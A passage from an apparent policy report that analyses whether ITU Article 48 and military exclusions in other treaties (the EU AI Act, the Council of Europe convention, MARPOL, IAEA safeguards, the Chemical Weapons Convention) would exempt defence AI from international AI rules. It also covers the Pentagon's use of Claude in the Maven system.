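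Gibson reported that governments in Doha agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use" of AI, support international standards and help developing countries build skills. These priorities continue the voluntary work and include no step towards binding rules. It is harder to tell how the American proposal fared, because the ITU has restricted access to the provisional text of the Final Acts, which 158 of the 179 participating states signed, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The published summary still uses the term "AI", so the United States probably failed to change it. The summary does not mention AI governance, regulation or ethics, so the conference may have accepted some of the limits the United States wanted.

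### A data centre is not a radio installation

No. 202 of the ITU Constitution covers "military radio installations". An army's data centre is a military installation, but its servers work without sending or receiving radio signals. A model is a file of numbers and a training run is the computation that produces it, so neither is an installation.

The drafters used wider terms elsewhere in the Constitution. Article 38 deals with "telecommunication channels and installations", which include cables. In Article 45, states recognise the need to take practicable steps to stop "electrical apparatus and installations of all kinds" from disturbing radio services. That would apply to a data centre whose power supplies leaked radio noise across a border. If the data centre belonged to an army, its government could not invoke Article 48 against a complaint, although recognising a need is a fairly weak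 duty.

Article 48 seems limited to radio, although a defence ministry might point out that its heading, "Installations for National Defence Services", does not mention radio. No. 202 does mention it, and Nos. 203 and 204 refer back to "these installations". The article also belongs to a chapter called "Special Provisions for Radio".

If an air force puts a satellite dish on the roof of its data centre, the exemption should extend only to the dish and the equipment that operates it. The dish is a military radio installation, but if the whole building counted as one because of the dish, a state could exempt any military data centre by adding an antenna.

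### AI inside a radar, a jammer or a drone

The case that Article 48 covers AI is much stronger for AI that operates a military radio, because a program that sets a transmitter's frequency or power is as much a part of the installation as the antenna is.

A military drone may carry several AI models. One switches the control link to a new frequency when somebody jams the old one, another steers by comparing camera images with a map, and a third picks out vehicles to attack. The model that switches frequencies is part of the radio installation. The steering and targeting models would still work with the radio off, so sharing an aircraft with a transmitter is not enough to bring them under Article 48.

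A radar is harder to divide. Because the clause is about radio, the test should be whether a model helps to send, receive or interpret the signal. A model that tells aircraft from flocks of birds meets that test because it interprets the radar's echoes. A model that takes the resulting track and recommends whether to fire does not, even if it runs on the same computer. The ministry would argue that the radar is a single machine, and the word "installations" gives that argument some support.

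Under that test, Article 48 would cover a model that decides which signals a jammer should disrupt, because choosing the target also means choosing the frequency. On a satellite, it would cover a model that points the communications beams but not one that searches the satellite's photographs for ships.

A model that qualifies for the exemption would still be subject to some rules. Suppose the Radio Regulations required any radio that uses AI to choose its frequencies to stay within authorised bands and log each change of frequency. No. 203 covers rules on frequencies, so an army would have to stay within the bands so far as possible. It could ignore the logging requirement, unless logging counts as a measure to prevent harmful interference. If the radio then disrupted a neighbour's air traffic control, the government could hardly blame the model for choosing a frequency that its engineers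 could have blocked in advance.

The exemption would also cover only the radio installation. The model in the radar may be a copy of one that a contractor trained elsewhere, and a rule on training would apply in full to that training run because it involved no radio installation.

### The argument for a general defence reservation

A government that wanted a wider exemption could argue that Article 48 reflects a general understanding that defence is outside the ITU's remit. The best textual support for this argument is Article 6, which appears in the Constitution's opening chapter, applies to "telecommunication offices and stations" whether they use radio or cable, and releases exempted services from all the ITU's treaties. The government could also cite the preamble's statement that each state has a "sovereign right" to regulate its telecommunication.

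However, Article 6 exempts only what Article 48 exempts. The sovereign right in the preamble is not specific to defence, and the states that recognised it also accepted duties in the same treaty. ITU members read Article 48 narrowly in 2015, when they decided that it does not cover government stations in general.

The Constitution has other clauses on national security. Article 34 lets a state cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous to its security, and Article 35 lets it suspend international services if it immediately notifies the other members. These clauses would add little if the treaty already contained a general reservation for security. They are imperfect evidence, since neither deals with armed forces, but they suggest that the drafters wrote security exceptions one at a time, each with its own limits. A government could probably use Article 34 to block traffic to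 a foreign chatbot it considered dangerous, but that would not exempt its own army's AI from any rules.

A ministry that wants to keep defence AI away from the ITU has a better argument in Article 1 than in Article 48. Article 1 sets out the Union's purposes, which concern telecommunications. Software that chooses targets without running a network or communicating over one arguably falls outside those purposes, as would software that reads X-rays in a hospital. Members have tolerated a broad reading of the purposes for voluntary work, including projects on AI in health and farming, but they would probably scrutinise a binding rule more closely.

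This objection is about the ITU's competence, though, and applies equally to civilian AI. If members added AI to the Union's purposes, the objection would no longer apply, but Article 48 would still protect only military radio.

### Four routes to AI rules

Governments could use the ITU to make AI rules in four ways. In each case, the drafters would have to write any broad exclusion for defence AI from scratch.

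| Route | How the rules are adopted | Would Article 48 apply automatically? | Who would write an exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the Constitution | Two-thirds vote at a Plenipotentiary Conference, then ratification | Only to military radio installations | The Plenipotentiary Conference |
| New or revised Administrative Regulations | Decision of a world conference, then consent by each state | Only to military radio installations | The conference, or one state for itself through a reservation |
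| Recommendations | Approval within the ITU's technical sectors | No, because there is no duty to exempt | The study group, or whoever later makes the standard compulsory |
| Separate treaty with the ITU as secretariat | Negotiation, then ratification | No | The negotiating states |

Amending the Constitution would give AI rules the firmest basis, but it would be slow because the next ordinary Plenipotentiary Conference is not due until 2030. Two-thirds of the members, or 130 of 194, could ask for an extraordinary one sooner. At a conference the size of Doha's, an amendment would need about 120 votes. States must ratify all the amendments from a conference as a single package, so a government could reject a new AI chapter only by rejecting every other amendment adopted with it.

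The United States opposes this route. On 9 March 2026, the deadline for submitting amendments to the Doha conference, it proposed leaving the entire Constitution and Convention unchanged. It argued in its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) that members could change policy more efficiently through resolutions. A resolution can direct the ITU's own work but could not impose treaty duties on companies or armies that develop AI.

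A new AI chapter would bind members through Article 3, which subjects them to all the obligations in the Constitution, so a rule on training runs in that chapter would not depend on Article 6 or its exception for defence. Delegates who wanted to exclude defence AI would have to write an exemption into the chapter or widen Article 48.

The voting rules would give an advantage to whoever drafted the first version. Under Article 55, a change to a proposed amendment needs the same two-thirds majority as the amendment itself. Supporters of a defence exclusion would need about 120 votes to add one to a proposal that covered all AI, and opponents would need as many to remove one from the original text. The opponents could still threaten to vote down the whole amendment, but that would leave them with no AI rules.

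The Administrative Regulations are easier to revise, but they cover less. Article 4 lists only two sets, so members would have to amend the Constitution to add a third for AI. They could instead put AI provisions into the existing sets. A World Radiocommunication Conference could regulate AI in radios. A World Conference on International Telecommunications, which revises the International Telecommunication Regulations, could deal with AI in telephone and data networks. Neither set would be a natural place for rules on training models, because Article 4 describes both as regulating "the use of telecommunications".

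Neither conference could narrow Article 48, but either could add a wider exclusion. Article 48 covers only radio installations, so without a wider exclusion, a military cable network that carried international services would have to follow any AI rules in the telecommunication regulations. A purely domestic cable network would normally fall outside Article 6 anyway.

It is doubtful that members will agree to hold a conference to revise those regulations. CircleID reported that some proposals before the Doha conference would have reopened treaty negotiations, while others would have ended the review of the regulations. The non-profit Internet Society opposed new negotiations and recalled how badly the 2012 conference had split over the internet. The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how the Doha conference settled the matter.

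If such a conference adopted AI rules without a defence exclusion, a state could still exempt its own armed forces by making a reservation when it signed, but other states could then decline to observe the same rule towards it.

Recommendations are the most likely route, since the ITU already produces them and the Doha conference asked for more. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* argues that governance happens in standards bodies when treaties are out of reach, and that China has recognised this while other countries have not. The first claim is too strong if governance means rules that governments must obey, but a voluntary standard can become compulsory when a law or contract refers to it. For example, the ITU and its partners have designed assessment frameworks for medical AI that national medicine regulators can adapt.

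Article 48 has no role in an ITU Recommendation on AI, because Recommendations impose no duty on military installations or anyone else. A study group could still limit a standard to civilian systems, and defence suppliers could help write that limit, because companies that join the ITU's technical sectors may take part in adopting Recommendations. The exclusion that mattered in practice would probably come later, from a parliament or a defence ministry. A parliament that made the standard compulsory would decide whether the law applied to the army, and a ministry buying AI agents could choose whether its contract required the ITU's method for verifying their identity.

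Governments could also negotiate a separate AI treaty and ask the ITU to serve as its secretariat. Article 42 lets members make "special arrangements" among themselves, and the ITU's Secretary-General can hold the official texts. But these arrangements are for telecommunication matters that "do not concern Member States in general", so a worldwide AI treaty would not fit. It would more likely be a standalone treaty, with ITU staff organising its meetings much as they do for the UN dialogue on AI governance.

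If an AI treaty used the ITU's staff, that would not make the ITU Constitution part of the treaty, so Article 48 would not apply to it. Article 48 also would not prevent the treaty from covering military radio, because states that "retain their entire freedom" over their military radios can use that freedom to accept limits in another agreement. They could therefore regulate the AI in a jammer more strictly by separate treaty than through the Radio Regulations. The negotiating states would have to decide whether to exclude defence AI. If they wrote a rule for "all AI systems" and added nothing about defence, it would apply to their armies.

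## Why negotiators would probably exclude defence AI

Governments excluded military AI from the European Union's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the UN resolution that set up the panel and the dialogue on AI. Negotiators at the ITU would probably do the same, but the two European precedents are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the organisations behind them already had limited powers over defence.

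### The European Union's AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of entity, so it covers contractors as well as ministries. The ITU Constitution is less clear about whether its military exemption covers contractors.

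The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded only military purposes. According to Verfassungsblog, the present wording of the exclusion dates from the final stage of talks between the EU's institutions. The blog also points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which is ordinary police work and stays under the Act. A court might have to decide whether a system for finding terrorists in a crowd serves national or public security.

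In 2022 the ITU's Board wanted to add the word "exclusively" to Article 48, but did not succeed. The AI Act includes this word, so a supplier cannot avoid the rules by also selling its product to an army. The army can still use the product for defence without following the Act.

*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives two reasons for the Act's military exclusion. One is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states. That reason concerns how power is divided between the EU and its members, so it has no equivalent at the ITU, where governments negotiate for themselves.

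The other reason is that public international law is a better framework for military AI. ITU delegates could easily borrow this argument, but it is only partly convincing. The law of armed conflict restricts whom an army may attack, and the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether new weapons would be lawful. But each state conducts that review itself and does not have to publish it. The protocol also has no rules on testing a model or keeping it under control during training.

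### Two clauses in the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Article 3 of the convention treats national security and national defence differently.

Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. If it does not, those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect its democratic institutions. Article 3(4) provides only that matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the convention.

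Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to search phone records for spies, and an army uses another to plan supply convoys. The government can leave the agency's model out of the convention only on the understanding that the searches are lawful. The army's model is excluded automatically, with no such condition.

According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), a national security activity that interferes with human rights is lawful only if it has a basis in law, and the relevant treaties may also require it to be necessary and proportionate. The exception applies only as far as the activity relates to national security. The convention therefore still covers a dual-use system when the state intends it for other purposes, and it covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake.

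Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption", but that description fits the defence clause better. Still, the conditions in Article 3(2) add little, since they mostly repeat duties that states already have under other treaties. For most European states, the main such treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which was the starting point for CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper from non-governmental organisations.

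The drafters took the defence clause almost word for word from the Council of Europe's Statute, which places national defence outside the organisation's remit. The European Commission (2025) also attributed the clause to the Statute when it proposed that the EU join the convention. The clause is therefore weak evidence of what governments would have chosen if the organisation had been free to deal with defence. The explanatory report adds that international law still covers defence AI.

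### The UN's "non-military domain"

The UN's case is better evidence, because the General Assembly excluded military matters even though it can discuss any question of peace and security, including disarmament. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to "the non-military domain".

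Governments made the resolution's non-military limit firmer as they negotiated. An early UN General Assembly draft only described the commitments of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement behind the panel and the dialogue, as non-military. The next draft said that the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. The draft of 17 July 2025 extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the dialogue, and the final resolution kept that wording. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August.

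The panel's forty experts write an annual research summary that must be "non-prescriptive", and the dialogue meets for up to two days a year, so neither can impose anything on an army. Governments still insisted on a military exclusion for both, and they would presumably insist harder on one for binding rules.

The resolution also placed the 2026 dialogue alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva, and ITU staff help to run both bodies. If governments later asked the ITU to host an AI agreement, many of the same officials would be involved and could copy this wording.

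The limit has a weakness that a treaty would have to fix. It appears in the preamble, without definitions of "military" or "non-military", and nobody is assigned to settle doubtful cases. The panel could probably report on the risks of a general-purpose model that armies also use, as long as it avoided the military use.

### Where governments discuss military AI

A separate resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, deals with AI in weapons and in systems that support military operations. It does not cover the civilian domain. Its definition of the military domain covers a system from the earliest design work to retirement, which could include a good deal of research before deployment.

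Government experts have also discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. They work by consensus, so one military power can block a text. A series of summits on responsible military AI, which began in The Hague in 2023, has produced voluntary commitments. So has a declaration that the United States launched the same year.

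In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on their own regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, and the two countries wanted to speed up that work, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The published list of deliverables does not exclude military incidents from the AI channel. But trade talks are an unlikely place to discuss weapons, and that is where the two governments had held their first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

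The presidents went further in Shenzhen on 19 November, at least in the American account. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also gave a narrower version, in which no "major military operation" should start without a human. The broader version would apply even to a model that assigns trucks to a supply route, while the narrower one might allow a drone to choose and attack a single vehicle on its own.

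China's account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as something Xi called for and does not mention military decisions. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted in late November.

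For now, the understanding is a political statement that one side has described in two different ways. Its subject matters for the forecast because it shows that both powers will discuss limits on military AI at the highest level. They also did so in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both times they chose direct talks between leaders, with no outside body to interpret or check what they had agreed.

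### Aircraft, warships and submarine fuel

Older treaties on civilian activities also exclude the military, but they usually keep more duties in place than the AI instruments do.

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on civil aviation, does not apply to state aircraft. These include any aircraft "used in military, customs and police services", so an aircraft's status depends on its use. This exclusion is wider than the exemption in Article 48, which does not cover ordinary policing. State aircraft still need permission to fly over another country, and governments must have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their state aircraft.

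Governments later added a ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In May 2025 the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization found that Russia had breached its obligations when a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. So a civilian body can rule on a military act if its treaty contains a specific duty and other states bring a case.

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, treats warships similarly. It does not apply to them or to other state ships on non-commercial service, but each government must ensure that these ships act consistently with the treaty "so far as is reasonable and practicable", through measures that do not impair their operations. A navy should therefore fit equipment that removes oil from waste water if the ship can carry it without losing military capability. Foreign port inspectors cannot board a warship,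 so only the navy's own government can check whether it has done so.

The wording resembles "so far as possible" in Article 48, probably because the problem is similar. Warships and merchant ships share the sea, just as military and civilian transmitters share the spectrum, and a complete exclusion would expose civilian users to harm they could not avoid. Much defence AI causes no such everyday interference, so civilian regulators have less reason to demand that some duties still apply to it. They would have more reason if military AI agents worked on the same networks as civilian agents.

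Nuclear safeguards have a more elaborate military exemption. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that it does not divert nuclear material to weapons. The treaty does not forbid other military uses, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, lets a state withdraw material from inspection for such a use.

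The state must first tell the IAEA about the military activity and make clear that it will not use the material for nuclear explosives. The state and the IAEA then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The IAEA does not approve the activity or receive classified information about it, but the state must keep it informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

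If a state withdraws 500 kg of enriched uranium for submarines, inspectors know how much left the civilian stock and how enriched it is, but they cannot see whether all of it is inside a reactor. This gap is serious because highly enriched submarine fuel could also be used in a bomb. No state had used this withdrawal procedure before Australia and Brazil began talks with the IAEA about their submarine programmes, so nobody knows yet how well it works.

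Paragraph 14 is still better than a simple exclusion, because the state has to announce what it is removing. An AI treaty could copy this for computer chips. A government that had declared 100,000 advanced chips might withdraw 20,000 for defence, report the number and type, and return them to inspection later. The method would work less well for models, because an army can copy a model in minutes, return one copy to a company and keep another, whereas uranium in a submarine cannot also be in a civilian power station.

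### How chemical weapons inspectors enter military sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons with no exclusion for armed forces. Armies may still use toxic chemicals for purposes that do not depend on their toxicity, such as fuelling rockets. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared military sites and has verified the destruction of the stockpiles that states declared.

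Any party can also request a "challenge inspection" of a site it suspects in another party's territory, including a military base. The suspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours.

The convention protects military secrets through "managed access", a set of rules for negotiating what inspectors may see. Suppose another state alleges that a naval laboratory that designs torpedoes is making nerve agent, and inspectors arrive. The navy may remove sensitive papers, cover the torpedoes and log off its computers. It may ask the inspectors to choose a set number of rooms at random instead of visiting them all. It may also limit the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals relevant to the convention, so that the results do not reveal the laboratory's other work.

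If the navy keeps one room closed, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the room is unrelated to the allegation. It might open the door briefly to one inspector, or let the team test air from the room. ITU Resolution 216, by contrast, does not require a state that withholds sensitive information to provide substitute evidence.

Managed access shows that secrecy alone does not force negotiators to exclude the military. There is less evidence from practice, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the first twenty-five years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments may have feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The OPCW has long experience of routine inspections at military sites, but mostly at sites the host government had declared.

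An AI inspection would also need an equivalent of the restricted chemical test. For example, it might need to show whether a military data centre had trained a model above an agreed size, without revealing the model, its training data or its purpose. Power use and records from the chips could help, but many small jobs may look much like a single large one.

| Rules | What triggers the exclusion | Who decides first | Remaining duties | Who can check |
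|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU Article 48 | Being a military radio installation | The state | Distress, interference and frequency rules, so far as possible | The Bureau and the Board, without a right to sensitive information |
| EU AI Act | An exclusively military, defence or national security purpose | The supplier or user | None under the Act | Regulators and courts, on whether the exclusion applies |
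| Council of Europe, national security | Activity related to protecting national security interests | The state | International law and respect for democratic institutions | Courts with jurisdiction over the activity |
| Council of Europe, national defence | Being a matter of national defence | The state | None under the convention, though other law applies | Courts, under other law |
| UN panel and dialogue | Being in the military domain | The panel and the dialogue's participants | None, since neither body imposes duties | Nobody |
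| Chicago Convention | Use in military, customs or police services | The state operating the aircraft | Permission to overfly, due regard for civil aircraft | Other states, which can bring a dispute |
| MARPOL | Being a warship or a state ship on non-commercial service | The ship's own state | Consistency with the rules, so far as reasonable and practicable | The ship's own state |
| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 14 | Notified military use other than explosives | The state, which then agrees terms with the IAEA | No explosives, reports on quantity and composition | The IAEA, except during the military use |
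| Chemical Weapons Convention | No military exclusion | Not applicable | All duties | The OPCW, through managed access |

### The case for an exclusion

Defence ministries would first argue that they need secrecy. This argument is stronger for AI than for large satellites, which other countries can observe, because they usually cannot see what a model does. A report on where a targeting model fails would show an enemy how to hide from it, and a list of training data might expose intelligence sources. Managed access could protect some of this information, but it would require years of technical work, and negotiators may not want to wait.

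Participation is probably a more important reason to exclude defence AI. An amendment to the ITU Constitution binds only the states that ratify it, so the countries with the most advanced defence AI could avoid limits on it by staying out, which would also free their civilian companies from the rules. Supporters would be tempted to exempt a few armies in order to cover the largest AI companies. That is a reasonable trade if most of the danger comes from the companies.

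Another argument for exclusion is that the ITU is the wrong place to negotiate about weapons. Its delegates are mostly telecommunications officials, and in the Baltic jamming dispute Russia's radio officials had no power over the transmitters. Disarmament diplomats know more about weapons and have closer links to defence ministries. But no existing forum has produced binding rules on military AI in general. If a civilian treaty leaves the subject to those forums and their members never agree, the exclusion becomes permanent by default.

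### The case against one

Some of the most serious risks from AI may be military. An AI system could misread a radar signal and recommend a nuclear response, or two automated defences could escalate a clash faster than commanders could stop it. A military model that escapes its developers' control is no safer than a civilian one, and secrecy might make it more dangerous, since fewer outsiders would have examined it.

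Rivals would also distrust a treaty that covered only civilian AI. Suppose States A and B both agree to limit the size of training runs, and inspectors visit all ten of B's commercial data centres. B then builds an eleventh and declares it military. A can see from satellite images how large the building is and roughly how much cooling it has, but not whether B is running logistics software there or training a model far above the limit. A's generals will ask for a similar building, and B will respond to that one in the same way. Both states could obey the treaty while continuing in secret the competition it was meant to slow.

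A company might also move risky research into a defence contract to escape the rules. ITU members took about seven years after the 2015 conference to agree on a procedure for challenging doubtful claims that satellites were military. A delay that long would do harm in the case of AI because the technology is changing so fast.

These objections are good reasons to at least require states to declare what they exclude. They are less likely to persuade negotiators to cover defence AI in full, because the governments that distrust a rival's military data centres are often the most anxious to keep inspectors out of their own.

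### When states have accepted military coverage

Governments have mostly accepted limits on their armed forces in treaties about a particular weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention could hardly have excluded armed forces, because they were its main subject. The Chicago Convention and MARPOL regulate largely civilian activities, so their drafters could leave armed forces out and still achieve most of what they wanted. General AI rules at the ITU would be closer to these aviation and shipping treaties.

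Even in weapons treaties, states accepted inspections under favourable conditions. Before negotiations on the chemical weapons ban ended, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their stocks, and protective equipment had reduced the weapons' value against a modern army. Rivals also gave up the same weapons at the same time, and inspectors had something physical to count or sample. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia shared these last two advantages, since it limited both countries' deployed nuclear warheads and allowed up to eighteen inspections a year. Russia still suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

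The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers armed forces but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a vast secret biological weapons programme for years. Including the military in a treaty therefore achieves much less if nobody can check whether it complies.

Defence AI meets few of these conditions today. Armies expect it to become more useful, the leading states are unlikely to accept equal limits while each hopes to get ahead, and software is hard to count. A narrow rule, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, has better prospects because armed forces would give up little by accepting it. The American and Chinese statements suggest such a rule is possible. Even this rule would be difficult to check, though, because it concerns how a government makes decisions inside its own command system.

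These treaties are too few to establish a statistical pattern, and the European ones involve many of the same governments. But the UN resolution, the weak bargaining position of states that want military coverage and American opposition to global AI rules are also reasons to expect a defence exclusion. If governments agreed on general AI rules through the ITU, the chance of an explicit defence exclusion would be high, perhaps 90 per cent. It would be lower for a separate treaty on the most dangerous AI systems, because such a treaty might be worthless to the main rivals unless it covered their armed forces. A serious accident with a military system could lower it further.

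The form of the exclusion is harder to predict. Negotiators in a hurry would probably copy the UN's "non-military domain" or the EU's purpose test, which would leave armed forces with few or no duties. Delegates who wanted more duties could point to the ITU's practice of making armed forces follow certain rules so far as possible, or to the nuclear procedure under which a state declares what it is withdrawing. Defence ministries might accept either of these more readily than inspections, because they could keep their secrets and still show other governments that the exclusion had limits.

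## Which AI activity would remain covered

Even a broad defence exclusion would probably leave most large training runs under the rules, because companies carry them out to sell models to the public. What the rules cover becomes less clear once a military licenses one of those models, as the American military has done with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model.

### Claude and the Maven system

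American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Claude's best-known military role has been inside the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, which Palantir builds.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence. Computer-vision models mark possible targets on the map. An officer can select one, compare the forces available nearby, order a strike and watch the result. Claude has powered the language features, which appear to let analysts ask the system questions in plain English and request possible courses of action. Another feature helps staff look up the rules on sharing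 intelligence with allies, so Maven uses language models for office work as well as targeting.

US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. Journalists have reported that Claude was part of the system during the war, but Claude's contribution to any particular strike does not appear to be public.

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The contract allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In August 2025 Anthropic also agreed to supply Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts, so even the specialised version was not purely military.

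That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that the Secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full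 court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

These rulings are about what the government may buy and from whom, so they do not settle what AI rules should cover. But the California record shows that once Claude is on military systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what officers ask it. A treaty that relied on suppliers to report military misuse would fail, because only the ministry would have the information.

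In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon AI contract. Treaty limits could still apply under such a clause, because a use that binding law forbids is not lawful. If the United States joined an AI treaty and gave it effect in domestic law, the treaty's limits would apply even where a supplier had dropped its own restrictions. They would not apply to these contracts if the treaty excluded defence.

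Replacing Claude does not remove the dual-use problem. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other AI companies in May 2026. As of September, it expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

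### Five cases

Suppose governments agree on AI rules through the ITU that require developers to give notice of training runs above a certain size, test the finished models for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. A clause modelled on Article 48 would leave states free to handle "military AI" as they choose, apart from a few remaining duties. The clause could define "military" by who owns the system, what it was built for or how people use it. No such clause exists, so any account of what it would cover is an inference from how existing exclusions work.

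| Activity | If ownership decides | If purpose decides | If actual use decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a model for public sale | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A defence ministry licenses that model | Covered, unless the ministry buys its copy | Original covered, a version built only for defence exempt | Defence tasks exempt, other tasks covered |
| Army and civilian customers share a data centre | Depends on who owns the building | Covered, if the purpose must be exclusively military | Army's share exempt |
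| A government trains a classified model | Exempt if the armed forces own it | Exempt if it is for defence | Unclear until somebody uses it |
| An army selects targets with AI | Exempt if the army owns the system | Exempt | Exempt |

Training a model for the public would most clearly remain covered, though careless drafting could still exempt it. If the clause excluded any model with "a defence purpose", a company with one army among its thousands of customers might claim that it had trained the model partly for defence. The word "exclusively", as in the EU's AI Act, would prevent that.

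An ownership test also has to refer to the model, not the computers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their chips from cloud companies, according to the research group Epoch AI. This makes little difference while the chips' owners are private, but if the test referred to the computers, a company that rented spare capacity at a military laboratory might gain an exemption.

Basing the exemption on ownership would produce strange results once a ministry licenses the model. The company normally still owns it, so the rules would apply in full on the battlefield, and the ministry could escape them by buying its copy outright. A test based on purpose is better, but Claude Gov might not qualify for the exemption under it because Congress and the courts can use the same models.

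Under a use test, the exemption depends on the task. This matters because, as Fortune (2026) reports, the vast majority of military work is unclassified and involves routine documents in personnel, logistics and contracting. The Pentagon has a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work. Under a use test, an army that used such a model to screen applicants for civilian jobs would have to follow the same rules as any other employer, but it would be exempt when it used the model to plan the movement of ammunition.

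The licence should not affect the original training run. If a contract signed in 2029 could exempt a run that finished in 2027, a company that had already broken the rules could escape them by finding a military customer.

Suppose a cloud company owns a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and an army rents 20,000 of them. Under an ownership test, the rules would cover all 100,000. If the army bought the data centre and rented 80,000 chips back to the company, the same test would exempt every chip, although nobody's work had changed. In either case, a use test would exempt only the 20,000 chips the army uses, and only while it is using them.

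That is the most sensible answer but also the hardest to check, because a cloud company can move work between chips quickly. Epoch AI cannot even rank by size the shares of computing power that the largest cloud companies rent out, give to their own AI laboratories and use in other products. An outsider would find it even harder to work out an army's share.

The main danger with the classified training run is that a government treats "secret" as meaning "military". An energy ministry might train a secret model to find weaknesses in the power grid. That is government work but not national defence, a distinction ITU members made for Article 48 in 2015.

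The Pentagon has discussed an arrangement that would further complicate an ownership test. According to The Decoder, companies would train military versions of their models in accredited data centres, on classified data owned by the Pentagon. Drafters would have to say whether the company's model or the government's data decided the matter. A use test gives no answer during training, because nobody has used the model yet. The best solution is probably to judge training by its purpose and the finished model by its use.

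A targeting system such as Maven would be exempt on that approach, but the exemption should not extend to the general-purpose model inside it. The developer would still have to give notice of the model's training run and test the model. If a coastguard later used the same software to search for missing boats, the ordinary rules would apply to that use.

### How much training companies do

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that researchers identified for 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Universities produced one on their own and five with companies. The researchers chose the models by hand, so the count is not exhaustive, and a secret military model would presumably not appear in it.

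The private sector also appears to hold most AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the private share rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. In a separate dataset on chip ownership, Epoch AI found that five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. "Sovereign AI" projects, which governments support in their national interest, made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales that year, but companies seem to own most of these projects too.

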